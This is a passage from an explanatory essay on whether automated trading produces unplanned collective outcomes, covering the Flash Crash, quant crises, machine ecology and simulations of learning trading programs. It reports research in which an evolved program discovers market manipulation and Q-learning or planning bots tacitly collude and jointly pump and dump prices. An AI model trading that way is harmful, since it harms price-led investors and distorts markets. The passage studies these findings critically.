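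Comparing sizes doesn't settle whether his orders contributed to the crash either. At that day's prices, his $200 million in orders amounted to fewer than 4,000 contracts, about a twentieth of what the fund company sold. But his orders stayed in the order book for hours, and programs that read the book may have lowered their bids because of them. There is no way to test what would have happened that afternoon without him.

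Sarao's case also complicates the idea of an outcome that no one intended. He intended to push the price down, and he pleaded guilty to crimes that involved doing so. But he made money from small, temporary movements on hundreds of days when nothing dramatic happened, and nobody charged him with planning a collapse of the whole market. The crash was much larger than anything he is known to have aimed at.

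### Did the crash behave as if it had a goal?

When an agent is blocked from pursuing a goal one way, it looks for another. The five-second trading pause happened to be a crude test for this behavior. If the system had been driving the price down as a goal, the fall would probably have resumed when trading restarted, or continued elsewhere.

In a sense, the selling did continue elsewhere. E-mini prices recovered, but hundreds of individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Someone inclined to see purpose in this might interpret it as a deliberate switch from futures to shares.

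But ordinary feedback explains the pattern better. By then, arbitrageurs had spread the selling to the share market, savers' stop orders were in place there, and many of the usual buyers had stopped trading. The shares would have kept falling for these reasons even if nothing had blocked the E-mini. The falls in individual shares also did not restart the fall in the index. Firms checked their data and started buying again, and prices recovered.

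### Other events, other mechanisms

The Flash Crash depended on a link between volume and selling. Three other episodes involved different links, so they help to separate general patterns from those specific to the Flash Crash.

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large amounts. These funds bought shares their models rated cheap and bet against those rated expensive, so they expected to be fairly safe whether the market rose or fell. Many held similar shares because they had found similar patterns in similar data.

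The leading explanation comes from the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They proposed that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere, and that this hurt every fund with the same bets. They tested this by running a simple computer strategy on historical prices. It lost money on three successive days and recovered most of it on the fourth, as expected if forced sales had moved prices temporarily. They inferred the first seller's existence from its effects but did not identify it.

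A small example shows why the losses spread. A fund with $10 million of capital borrows to hold $40 million of shares and to bet $40 million against others. Its positions total eight times its capital, the most its risk limit allows. A rival closes the same positions, which pushes the shares the fund holds down by 2% and the shares it bet against up by 2%. The fund loses $800,000 on each side and has $8.4 million left. Its positions still total $80 million, but its limit is now $67.2 million, so it has to close $12.8 million of them, or 16%. Those trades push prices further in the same direction, and the next fund with similar positions takes a loss too.

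Each fund was selling to stay within a safe level of risk, but together they made the risk worse. This took days rather than minutes, and managers took part in many of the decisions to sell, so this kind of outcome doesn't depend on speed. It didn't look like a goal either, since prices turned around when the forced selling eased.

On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and then fell back between about 9.33 and 9.45 in the morning, with no news to explain it. The market for these bonds is one of the largest and most heavily traded in the world. In a joint 2015 report, staff of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the market regulators found no single cause. Orders waiting in the book had thinned out beforehand, and some dealers had protected themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices or withdrawing offers to sell, so modest buying could move the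 price a long way.

This event had no counterpart to the sale of 75,000 contracts, which suggests that a thin market can move sharply without one very large order. The price also rose before it reversed, which counts against the idea that automated markets have acquired a tendency to push prices down. Dealers limiting their own exposure can amplify a movement in either direction. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that the Flash Crash had seemed like an isolated event until that day.

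The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 followed an American threat of steep new tariffs on Chinese goods. But prices fell much further than the threat seemed to justify, because of how crypto exchanges handle borrowing.

On these exchanges, a trader can deposit $1,000 and take a position worth $10,000. If the price drops by 9%, only $100 of the deposit is left, and around that point the exchange's program sells the position. The exchange does this so the trader can't lose more than the deposit and leave others unpaid. But when many traders have borrowed heavily, each forced sale can trigger the next, as with programs that sell at different thresholds.

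If the exchange can't sell a failed position at a good enough price and its reserve fund can't cover the loss, it closes the positions of traders on the winning side, usually starting with those who have the largest profits and the most borrowing. The industry calls this auto-deleveraging. It keeps the exchange solvent, but it can hurt traders who had been careful.

Suppose a fund owns $1 million of a coin and has sold $1 million of futures to protect itself. When the price crashes, the futures make a large profit, so the exchange closes them. The fund keeps that profit but is no longer protected if the price falls further. It may then sell its coins, which adds to the selling that the rule was supposed to contain.

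In auto-deleveraging, a program picks out particular traders and closes their positions in an order chosen by the exchange's staff. This looks more purposeful than anything in the other cases, but the purpose was the staff's. Exchanges also publish their rules for closing positions, and anyone who reads them can work out that forced sales may cause more forced sales, as they did in the wider cascade. Participants can fail to intend an outcome they could easily have foreseen, which will matter for deciding who is responsible.

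### Panics without machines

A sceptic could reply that none of this has much to do with computers. People have produced crashes that no one wanted for as long as there have been markets. In a bank run, each depositor wants only to get their own money out before the bank fails, but the rush of withdrawals makes it fail. American shares crashed in 1929, when people traded by voice and on paper. On 28 May 1962, decades before high-frequency trading, the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by 5.7%, and it regained most of the loss the next day.

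The evidence on whether computerised trading caused the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost over a fifth of its value in one day, is mixed. Many large investors were using a method called portfolio insurance, which involved selling more futures as prices fell. Computers did the calculations, and the rule created feedback much like that of a modern trading program, so critics blamed computerised trading. But share markets fell around the world, including in countries that had little of it. In *The International Crash of October 1987*, the economist Richard Roll compared these markets and found that the way a market was organised explained almost none of its fall once he accounted for how strongly it usually moved with the rest of the world.

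Breakdowns have not clearly become more common as trading has become more automated. Gao and Mizrach studied American shares from 1993 to 2011 and found episodes of severely disrupted trading in every year. Apart from the financial crisis, these episodes became less frequent after new trading rules encouraged competition among electronic exchanges. By their count, 2010 was not an especially bad year.

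Unintended crashes don't require automation. In 2010, automation mainly made the crash faster and left fewer moments at which someone might have reconsidered. A person who had to sell 75,000 contracts by hand would have watched the price fall and had several hours in which to stop. The program could not respond to the fall because its users had set it to ignore the price. But prices also recovered quickly, within half an hour, whereas the Dow took about two years to regain its level from before the 1987 crash.

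The human cases also make it harder to treat a market crash as evidence of a new kind of agent. A crowd of depositors can destroy a bank even though the crowd has no aim of its own and its members would usually prefer the bank to survive. If each depositor used a program that withdrew their money at the first sign of trouble, the bank would fail sooner but for the same reason.

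## How do competition and automated search produce strategies no one wrote?

Most trading programs follow the same rules during a crash as they did that morning, but the mix of programs changes over months and years. Firms give more money to the programs that profit, shut down those that lose money, and copy what seems to work for their rivals. A strategy can come to dominate a market this way without anyone deciding that it should.

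### Selection without foresight

The economist Armen Alchian described this process in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving would be on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight they never had. Alchian argued that firms similarly survive competition if they make a profit, whether they planned well or were lucky. Firms also imitate successful rivals, and an imperfect copy sometimes does better than the original.

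In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), Andrew Lo applied evolutionary ideas to finance. He argued that traders rely on rules of thumb learned by trial and error, so a market's efficiency depends on its conditions and on who is competing in it. A strategy that stopped working years ago can become profitable again, whereas the standard theory of efficient markets holds that competition removes any easy profit.

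A mathematical version came from Doyne Farmer, a physicist who worked at a trading firm called Prediction Company. Farmer, in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, treats a strategy as a species and the capital invested in it as the species' population. In simplified form, the capital cⱼ in strategy j changes over time as

dcⱼ/dt = cⱼ (μⱼ + Σ gᵢⱼ cᵢ) + γⱼ

Here gᵢⱼ is how much each dollar in strategy i adds to or takes from strategy j's rate of return. The term μⱼ is the return from outside sources such as dividends, and γⱼ is money that arrives for reasons other than profit. Biologists use equations of this form for predators and prey. Two strategies may compete, one may gain at the other's expense, or each may gain from the other. When a strategy trades, its own buying raises the price it pays, so it also competes with itself and gⱼⱼ is negative.

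Farmer points out two ways in which trading strategies evolve differently from animals. A firm can combine parts of any two strategies, whereas animals of different species usually can't interbreed. People can also invent a strategy to solve a particular problem, which is presumably much faster than waiting for a useful one to arise by chance.

### How fast selection works

Suppose one strategy has 1% of the capital in a market and earns 3% a month, while everything else earns 1%, and everyone reinvests their profits. The ratio of the strategy's capital to the rest starts at 1/99 and grows each month by a factor of 1.03/1.01. The strategy has half the capital when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

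ln 99 ÷ ln (1.03/1.01) ≈ 234 months

or about nineteen and a half years. Halfway through, it still has less than a tenth of the capital.

Copying is much faster because profits don't have to accumulate first. A firm might run 100 programs, only one of which uses the better strategy. If each month it closes some of its weakest programs and doubles the number using the better strategy, 64 of the 100 will be using it after six months. Outside investors also speed up a fund's growth. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests everything needs about thirty years to grow from $1 million to $1 billion, by Farmer's estimate, but only ten if new investors help it double every year.

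A firm that copies a strategy quickly can mistake luck for skill. Suppose the gap between the two strategies averages two percentage points a month but varies from month to month with a standard deviation of five points. It then takes 25 months before the average gap is twice its standard error. A firm that copies after three good months will often copy a strategy that was merely lucky, so fast copying doesn't reliably spread the best strategy.

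Size also limits how far a good strategy can spread. Say a strategy earns 3% a month on small sums but loses one percentage point of return for every $100 million invested in it. At $150 million it earns 1.5%, or $2.25 million a month. At $200 million it earns 1%, or $2 million, and at $300 million it earns nothing. A firm that understands this will stop at $150 million, and successful fund managers close their funds to new money for this reason. The strategy in the earlier example would probably never reach half of a large market, because its advantage would disappear first.

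Competition pushes total investment past this limit. If two firms discover the same strategy and each maximises its own profit, each invests $100 million and earns $1 million a month. Both would earn more if each stopped at $75 million. With nine firms, total investment rises to $270 million and the monthly return falls to 0.3%, so the firms have almost eliminated the opportunity, although none of them wanted to.

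Exploiting one pattern can also create another. If a share tends to rise every Friday, traders will buy it on Thursday, and their buying raises Thursday's price. In Farmer's calculation, if traders keep adding money until no profit is left, the whole rise moves to the earlier day. Someone may then find a strategy that exploits the new pattern, so each firm's trading changes which strategies will work next.

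### A market with three species

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market with one share, one bond and three strategies. Value investors buy when the share looks cheap compared with its expected dividends. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders trade mostly at random. Each strategy's wealth W grows or shrinks with its return π:

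W(t+1) = (1 + f π(t)) W(t)

The number f sets how strongly money follows performance. At f = 1, a strategy keeps its profits and losses. When f is above 1, it also attracts outside money when it does well.

Each strategy's average return fell as its own wealth grew. Averaged over many runs, most starting points led towards a balance in which noise traders had about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. All three then earned about 2.05% a year, almost the same as the 2% from holding the share. But individual runs strayed far from this balance, and the shares of wealth were often still more than 20% away from it after 200 simulated years.

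Making money move faster by raising f from 0.1 to 3 barely changed how quickly the market approached its long-run pattern, because the differences in average return were small compared with the effect of luck. Scholl and colleagues give an example using the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. An investor would need roughly 400 years of results to confirm that a strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 rather than the 0.5 or so of the American share index.

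The mix of strategies also affected the market's stability. In one representative 200-year run, it accounted for 79% of the variation in how much the price moved. The price swung most when value investors had suddenly lost wealth while trend followers still had a lot. The rules of the three strategies never changed, much as the high-frequency programs seem to have kept following their rules in the Flash Crash.

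At one extreme mix, the strategies formed a circle in which value investors profited from noise traders, trend followers from value investors, and noise traders from trend followers. Nobody had programmed this circle into the model, but people had written all three strategies, and the simulation could not produce a fourth. As an obvious next step, Scholl and colleagues suggest letting new strategies evolve.

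### Searching for rules automatically

Many firms have people look for new strategies, but a computer can do much of the searching. Suppose a researcher writes a template: buy when the price has risen by x% over y days, and sell after z days. A program can then search for good values of x, y and z.

1. It generates 1,000 random combinations.
2. It tests each one on ten years of past prices, subtracting the cost of trading.
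3. It keeps the 50 that made the most money.
4. It makes new combinations by taking x from one survivor and y and z from another, and by changing some numbers slightly at random.
5. It tests the new combinations and repeats the cycle, perhaps hundreds of times.

This is called a genetic algorithm because it resembles breeding. The winning rule might be to buy after a rise of 1.7% over 23 days and sell four days later. No one wrote that rule, and perhaps no one can explain why it made money, but a person wrote the template.

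Trading firms were already working in a similar way in 2000, when Farmer wrote that Prediction Company's strategy relied completely on "evolving automata". Computers made the decisions without human intervention, using programs the firm had developed through trial and error on historical data.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, removed the template. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share, or do nothing. There are about 10³⁸² such lists, so a computer could never try them all. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists and ran each one in a simulated market with 900 other traders. It kept the 400 most profitable lists unchanged, replaced many of the others with combinations of those 400, and randomly altered some actions in every list outside the top 400. It did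 this for 1,500 generations, which required 15 million simulated markets.

In the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. Other traders saw the rise and expected it to continue, so the price kept climbing after the program slowed its buying. The program then sold them its shares at the higher prices. Mizuta calls this market manipulation, though whether it legally counts as manipulation can depend on what someone intended. The program's instructions did not mention manipulation, but it was rewarded for profit, and manipulation was profitable in this market.

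Mizuta then repeated the search using a backtest, a replay like the ones brokers use to test execution algorithms. The program's trades did not affect prices in the replay, so it had no way to discover manipulation. Instead, it mostly bought shares while they were below their "fundamental value", which the simulation set at 10,000. Buying below that value was a sure profit because the simulation also used it to price any shares left at the end.

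The experiment shows that a search for profit can find manipulation without anyone asking for it. It is much weaker evidence of how likely this is in a real market. Mizuta ran the search only once, and all 15 million markets contained the same 900 traders making the same random choices. The winning list was tailored to that one sequence of events and could not react if anything changed. The traders were also unusually easy to fool. Each one's weight on recent price movements was a random number between 0 and 100, but its weight on fundamental value was between 0 and 1. Most of them were therefore influenced far more by the trend, and anyone who could start a trend could profit from it.

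Real traders can sometimes be led in a similar way. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite a study of an online cryptocurrency marketplace in which people rushed to buy after a bot bought.

Backtests, unlike simulators, don't reward programs for moving prices, but live trading can. Suppose a firm runs twenty programs that all passed the same backtest, and one of them happens to push prices in its favour. It earns more than the others, so the manager gives it more money, possibly without knowing where the extra profit comes from. Selection would then favour manipulation that the original search could not have found. Programs that keep learning while they trade could find it more directly.

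### Language models as researchers

A genetic algorithm usually searches among strategies whose form someone has specified. A language model can also change the form, because it can write new code. In *R&D-Agent-Quant* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues describe a system in which language models propose an idea about what predicts share returns, write a program to test it, run the program on past data, and use the results to choose the next idea. The system can revise both the predictive signals and the model that combines them.

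Tang and colleagues' *AlphaAgent* (2025) also uses language models to propose and revise trading signals, but it defends against crowding by penalising signals that are too complicated or too similar to known ones. This makes sense because several firms can quickly use up one opportunity. But it does not guarantee variety across the market, since firms that use the same language model may get similar new ideas.

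People still set the objective, choose the data and decide whether to deploy the result, as they do with any trading program that learns. They also decide what trading costs to assume, which assets the program may trade and when to stop the search. In a simulator, they even decide how the other traders behave, as Mizuta did.

### Why most discoveries fail

A search that tries enough rules will find some that worked in the past by chance, which is called overfitting. Farmer calls one form of it the "millionth monkey" problem, where some fund managers in a large enough group will have excellent records even if none has any skill.

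Suppose a program tests 1,000 trading rules, each with a true average profit of zero. If their results are independent and follow a bell curve, about 23 of them will show an average profit more than two standard errors above zero, a common test of whether a result is more than luck. A search that keeps the rule with the best result will pick one of these.

The usual remedy is to set some data aside and test the winners on it. On average, fewer than one of the 23 worthless rules would pass again. But this works only if the search never uses the reserved data. If researchers revise their rules whenever the rules fail the second test, they are searching that data too, and the final winner may again be lucky. A language model trained on text from 2024 may also have read about the winners and losers of 2022, so it could do well in a test on 2022 prices because it remembers what happened, even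 if its ideas are poor.

Overfitting limits what automated search can achieve, but a rule that worked in a backtest only by chance still places real orders once a firm deploys it, and other programs may respond to those orders. The firm will probably shut the rule down eventually, though it can take years to tell a bad strategy from an unlucky one.

### Is there a machine ecology?

The evidence so far concerns models and individual firms. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues made a much larger claim about actual markets, arguing that trading programs form a distinct system with its own behaviour at speeds beyond human reaction. They published a revised version in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

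A search of American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 found 18,520 sudden movements, or about fourteen per trading day across the market. In each, a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. One share lost 14% of its price in 25 milliseconds.

A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and react. Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of price movements changed at around these timescales. The sizes of movements lasting over a second fitted a power law, in which larger movements become steadily rarer. When they included shorter movements, the fit became much worse, starting at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. They concluded that people and machines together set prices over longer periods,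 but machines alone set them over shorter ones.

Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders watch the last m price movements and use whichever of their strategies has worked best recently. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so m is small. That leaves few strategies to choose from, and many traders end up using the same one.

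If 1,000 traders each consider the last twelve price movements, there are 8,192 possible strategies, and few traders share one. Their buying and selling mostly cancel out, and the model's formula gives a typical price movement of about 30 units. If they consider only the last three movements, there are just 16 strategies, with about 62 traders for each. Large groups then buy or sell together, and the typical price movement is at least 144 units. None of the traders knows about the others in its group, and no one planned for them to act together.

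The model is plausible, but sudden price movements can also arise in other ways. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examined 5,140 events from four especially volatile months and traced most of them to a type of order and the rules around it.

The rules for American shares prohibit an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one on another exchange, but they don't protect offers further down the other exchange's order book. A trader in a hurry can send intermarket sweep orders to take the best price on every exchange at once. Each exchange can then fill its order immediately without checking the others.

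Suppose exchanges A and B both have a bid for 100 shares at $20.00. Exchange B also has a bid for 5,000 at $19.99, but A's next bids are for a few hundred shares each at $19.90, $19.80, $19.70 and so on. A trader sends a sweep order to sell 100 shares on B and 2,000 on A. The order on A fills one bid after another, and the price falls by more than 0.8% in a fraction of a second. The 5,000-share bid on B goes unused. A single decision has produced many trades in a row at falling prices, which look like a small crash on a price chart.

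Golub and colleagues classed 67.85% of the events as started by sweep orders. Another 4.64% started when exchanges automatically passed on part of an order and filled the rest themselves, and the remaining 27.51% fitted neither category. In one example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, 57 of them labelled as sweeps.

This weakens two of Johnson and colleagues' arguments. The first is that rises were about as common as falls, which suggests that a faulty rule about falling prices was not to blame. But sweep orders can empty either side of an order book, so they would produce both rises and falls. The second is that the events were too fast for a person to react to. A person could still have caused them, because someone who presses a button to sell 2,000 shares can set off fifty trades before seeing the first one.

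The timing of the events also has a simpler explanation than a new kind of system. Of the 18,520 events, 2,919 (almost one in six) happened in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. The ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial companies, which Johnson and colleagues took as a hint that tiny "fractures" were connected to the wider collapse. But bank shares were exceptionally volatile during the crisis, so one would expect more sudden movements in them anyway.

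Golub and colleagues still suspected high-frequency traders of sending many of the sweep orders, although their data did not identify the senders. In 38% of the events, the best published offers disappeared before anyone traded on them, which suggests that some programs were withdrawing offers while others traded aggressively. The label on an order also isn't enough to tell why a trader sent it or why the order book was so thin at that moment. Interacting programs could have contributed to both the decision and the thin book.

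More recent data point towards thin order books. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen beforehand, and the largest jumps usually involved little trading. Many events came just after the main session opened or closed, when fewer orders are waiting. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, almost all in American Airlines shares, during a rush of buying that had forced traders who had bet against certain companies to buy too.

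Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of liquidity caused many of the events, regardless of who was trading, and that interactions between different kinds of trader do not appear to be responsible. Their evidence for the shortages is stronger than their evidence against interactions. They had prices and trades but not the full order book, and programs that cancel their offers in response to each other also cause a shortage of liquidity.

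A machine ecology in the modest sense almost certainly exists, because programs make up most of the market and affect each other's profits. But the 18,520 events don't show that a new collective strategy produced them, and a single large order in a thin market can explain many of them. To find out which programs profit from which others, researchers would need to know who traded with whom. Scholl and colleagues compare lacking this information to knowing that one animal ate another without knowing either one's species.

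## What do trading programs that learn do when they meet?

Researchers can't see which programs trade with each other in a real market, but they can build a small simulated market and record everything. Most such experiments use Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of what action a is worth in situation s.

### One step of learning

The rule for correcting an estimate can be rearranged as a weighted average of the old estimate and the new evidence:

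Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Say α is 0.1, γ is 0.95, and the program estimates that a large order is worth 50 and a small one 48. It places the large order and earns 20. Its highest estimate for any order in the next situation is 40, so this trade implies a value of 20 + 0.95 × 40 = 58 for the large order. The program raises its estimate for the large order to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 58 = 50.8. The estimate for the small order stays at 48, because the program only updates the action it took.

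If bad luck had produced a loss of 60 instead, the evidence would have been worth −22 and the estimate would have dropped to 42.8. The program would choose the small order next time. That estimate might be far too low, but it wouldn't change until the program happened to try the large order again. A program soon corrects an estimate that is too high, because it repeats the action and gets more evidence about it.

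When several learning programs trade in one market, each program's reward also depends on what the others have learned. No general proof shows where such a system will settle, so researchers have to run it to find out.

### A market with two speculators

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether trading programs that learn would compete or tacitly collude. The National Bureau of Economic Research released it as a working paper, without peer review, and by July 2025 Dou and colleagues were revising it for the *American Economic Review*.

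Their market trades a contract that expires at the end of each round, like an option on its last day. It has four kinds of participant:

- The speculators, normally two, know exactly what the contract will pay.
- A noise trader buys or sells a random amount, for reasons unrelated to the contract's value.
- Price-led investors ignore news about the contract and buy more of it the further its price falls below its usual value. They might be pension funds buying protection or small investors who trade on price charts.
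- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, but not who sent what. It sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

Suppose the contract usually pays $100, the speculators know that today it will pay $112, and each contract they buy raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys 400. The price rises from $100 to $108, and each speculator makes $4 on each of its 400 contracts, or $1,600. If they bought only 300 each, the price would stop at $106 and each would make $1,800. But either could then cheat by buying 450, which would earn the cheater $2,025 and leave the other with $1,350.

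Dou and colleagues measure collusion with an index:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the speculators' observed profit, πᴺ is the profit they would make under competition, and πᴹ is the profit they would make as a perfect cartel. The index is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. If the competitive profit is 100, the cartel profit 160 and the observed profit 136, the index is 36/60, or 0.6.

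A high index can mean only a small increase in profit. In the contract example, an index of 0.75 corresponds to a profit of $1,750 instead of $1,600, about 9% more.

### How the programs trained

Dou and colleagues replaced the two speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program's inputs were the last round's price, the last round's value and the current value. With 31 price levels, ten values and fifteen order sizes, each program kept 46,500 estimates, one for each combination of inputs and order size. The programs could not send messages and were not told that they had a rival. At first they chose orders at random, and the random choices became rarer as training went on. A run ended when neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row. The experiment included 1,000 separate runs of each version of the market.

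Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take nearly three and a half years of American trading days, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. At one round per millisecond, the shortest training would fit into one trading day, but the longest would take more than eight years.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. This deals with the time needed, but the two programs in the experiment learned together, while a firm's simulator contains only the rivals the firm puts there. Two programs from different firms might therefore each behave in ways that the other never encountered in training.

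Newer learning methods may also need less time. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, a paper on product-pricing programs, cites work by Frick (2026) in which a newer method reached prices above the competitive level with much less training than standard Q-learning.

The simulated market is also far more stable than a real one. The same two programs met under the same rules for millions of rounds, but real firms keep replacing their programs. A new program could break up a pattern that took years to form.

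### Collusion through the price

In one version of the market, where the noise trader's orders were small and there were many price-led investors, the index averaged about 0.75 and the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues then disturbed the trained programs to find out what kept profits high.

The first test added an unexpected order that moved the price against the programs. When the order was about 0.25% of the size of a program's typical order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount in each case. The reaction was much weaker in the round after that.

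Next they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. That program gained and the other lost. In the following round both traded aggressively, and both lost.

Economists described this kind of behaviour in human cartels in the 1980s and call it a price-trigger strategy. Cartel members can't see each other's sales, so they treat a suspicious price as a sign of cheating and compete hard for a while. The threat of this makes cheating unprofitable. As a check, Dou and colleagues withheld the last round's price from the programs, which then could not learn the strategy, and the index fell to zero.

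The programs seem to reach this behaviour in stages. Early on, when both trade at random, large orders earn more than small ones. As the random choices become rarer, both programs place large orders at the same time, so profits shrink and their estimates for large orders fall. Eventually small orders have the higher estimate in rounds that follow a moderate price movement. Once both programs place small orders, the price again moves only moderately, so the same situation returns and the good profits reinforce the choice of small orders. After a big price movement, large orders still have the higher estimate, so the programs go back to placing them. This works as the punishment, although neither program represents a rival or the idea of cheating.

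Nobody wrote this strategy, and it works only because both programs follow it. Each program's pursuit of its own profit explains the whole pattern, including its return after a disturbance, though one might also expect that return from a collective with its own goal. When the programs lost access to the last price, they did not find another way to collude, but the experiment gave them little else to use. Deciding whether a colluding group could count as one agent requires a stricter test than this.

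The conditions were also unusually favourable, because few real markets have so little noise trading relative to speculators' trading. By the model's formulas, the noise trader's typical order was about a thousandth the size of a speculator's, so the price revealed almost exactly how much the two programs had traded.

Two speculators is also a small number. When Dou and colleagues raised the number from two to nine in the low-noise market, the index declined from four speculators upwards. But the possible gain from collusion grows with the group. In the contract example, nine speculators would make $144 each if they competed and $400 each as a cartel, so an index of just 0.1 would raise their profits 18% above the competitive level. The relevant number may also be smaller than the number of traders in the market, since Kirilenko and colleagues counted only sixteen high-frequency traders among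 more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini market.

The model also assigns speculation and market making to separate traders. In most modern markets any trader can do both, as *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) points out, so a more realistic test would need many learning traders who can also provide liquidity.

### Collusion by mistake

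In another version of the market, the noise trader's orders were about as large as a speculator's. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition, but they behaved differently. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively, it gained at the other's expense, and neither program reacted in the next round.

This happens because Q-learning corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. If the noise trader happens to buy at the same time as a program, the price rises and the program's profit shrinks or becomes a loss, with the greatest loss on a large order. The program lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the noise trader sells, the program's estimate for large orders becomes too high, but the program keeps placing them until the estimate comes back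 down. After millions of rounds, both programs have largely stopped trading aggressively, and each makes more money because the other has too.

Dou and colleagues call collusion from the learning bias "artificial stupidity" and collusion from price-trigger strategies "artificial intelligence". Which of them appears depends on how much the price reveals about the speculators' orders. Price-trigger strategies appeared only with little noise and many price-led investors. With few such investors, the market maker concentrated on working out the contract's true value, so the speculators had to trade cautiously to avoid revealing it. The price then revealed little about their orders, and only the learning bias produced collusion, whatever the amount of noise.

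With many price-led investors, the index fell as noise increased, because price triggers stopped working, and then rose again as the bias grew stronger. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank (ECB) forum, Goldstein (2026) says that collusion did not occur at medium levels of noise. But the 2025 paper reports that profits stayed above the competitive level throughout, so it is safer to say that collusion was weakest at those levels.

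Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion". He wrote that to collude is to have a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues deny any agreement, communication or intent. They instead define collusion as behaviour in which traders make more than they would under competition, and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense but doesn't.

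Brown's objection is stronger against the learning bias than against the price trigger. Programs that retaliate against aggressive trading do much of what a cartel does, but programs that have only learned to avoid large orders do not. Dou and colleagues accept that earlier researchers might not have counted such avoidance as collusion. The bots' profits resemble a cartel's more than their behaviour does, though Fortune (2025) wrote that they formed "de-facto cartels".

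The learning bias therefore produces an outcome that no one planned, but that outcome is hardly a strategy, and it doesn't suggest that the programs have formed a collective agent. An agent would act differently if another action served its goal better, but each of these programs could earn more by placing larger orders and doesn't.

The result also depends on how the programs learn. Dou and colleagues varied the learning rate α and how quickly the programs stopped making random choices, and found collusion across a broad range. But they limited the claim to settings that let the programs learn reasonably well, and they tested only versions of Q-learning. A firm that used a different method, or tested larger orders for long enough, could make more money without provoking retaliation. Competition should therefore gradually end this kind of collusion, at least where firms can tell a better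 strategy from a lucky one. A price-trigger strategy should last longer because it makes deviating costly.

### Who pays for it

Both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate. In the contract example, where the true value is $112, the price is $108 under competition and $106 under a cartel. Dou and colleagues found that when there was more collusion, prices were less informative, mispricing was greater and liquidity was lower.

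In the low-noise market, each program made a profit of about 54 units per round, and the price-led investors lost about 108. In the high-noise market, each program made about the same profit, but the price-led investors lost 88 and the noise trader lost 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both.

There is little evidence from live markets either way. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. He still considers the simulations quite credible because a program, unlike a person in a laboratory, does not react to being in an experiment. This fairly answers one common doubt about experiments, but a program's behaviour also depends on its market, and a real market is noisier, has more traders and changes more often than the simulated one.

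### Programs that plan

The programs in the first study only reacted to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since tested programs with a planning module, which predicts how today's trades will change the situations the program faces later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises the work.

The market in this study included trend followers, and arbitrageurs who had limited means to trade against mispricing. When good news arrived, the planning programs bought heavily together and pushed the price above the contract's true value. The trend followers bought too, and the programs then sold to them at the inflated price. The same scheme worked in reverse after bad news.

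This is harder to coordinate than trading less. Suppose two speculators hold 300 contracts each, the price has reached $120, the true value is $112, and each contract sold lowers the price by one cent. The first to sell gets an average of about $118.50 per contract, and the second gets about $115.50. Selling first earns $900 more, so each has a reason to abandon the plan just as it starts to work. Early cheating is also hard to punish, because without a large bubble there is little profit to take away from the cheat.

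The programs overcame both problems without communicating. They used what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules", a more complicated version of the strategy in the first study. According to Goldstein, the coordinated selling produced crash-like reversals, and prices became more volatile.

The evolved program in Mizuta's experiment also learned to start a trend and sell to the traders who followed it, but it was a single program. Here, several programs that learned separately carried out the two halves of the scheme together, making this the clearest case so far of an unplanned strategy spread across programs. It still isn't evidence of an unplanned collective, because the researchers rewarded each program only for its own profit and deliberately gave it the ability to look ahead.

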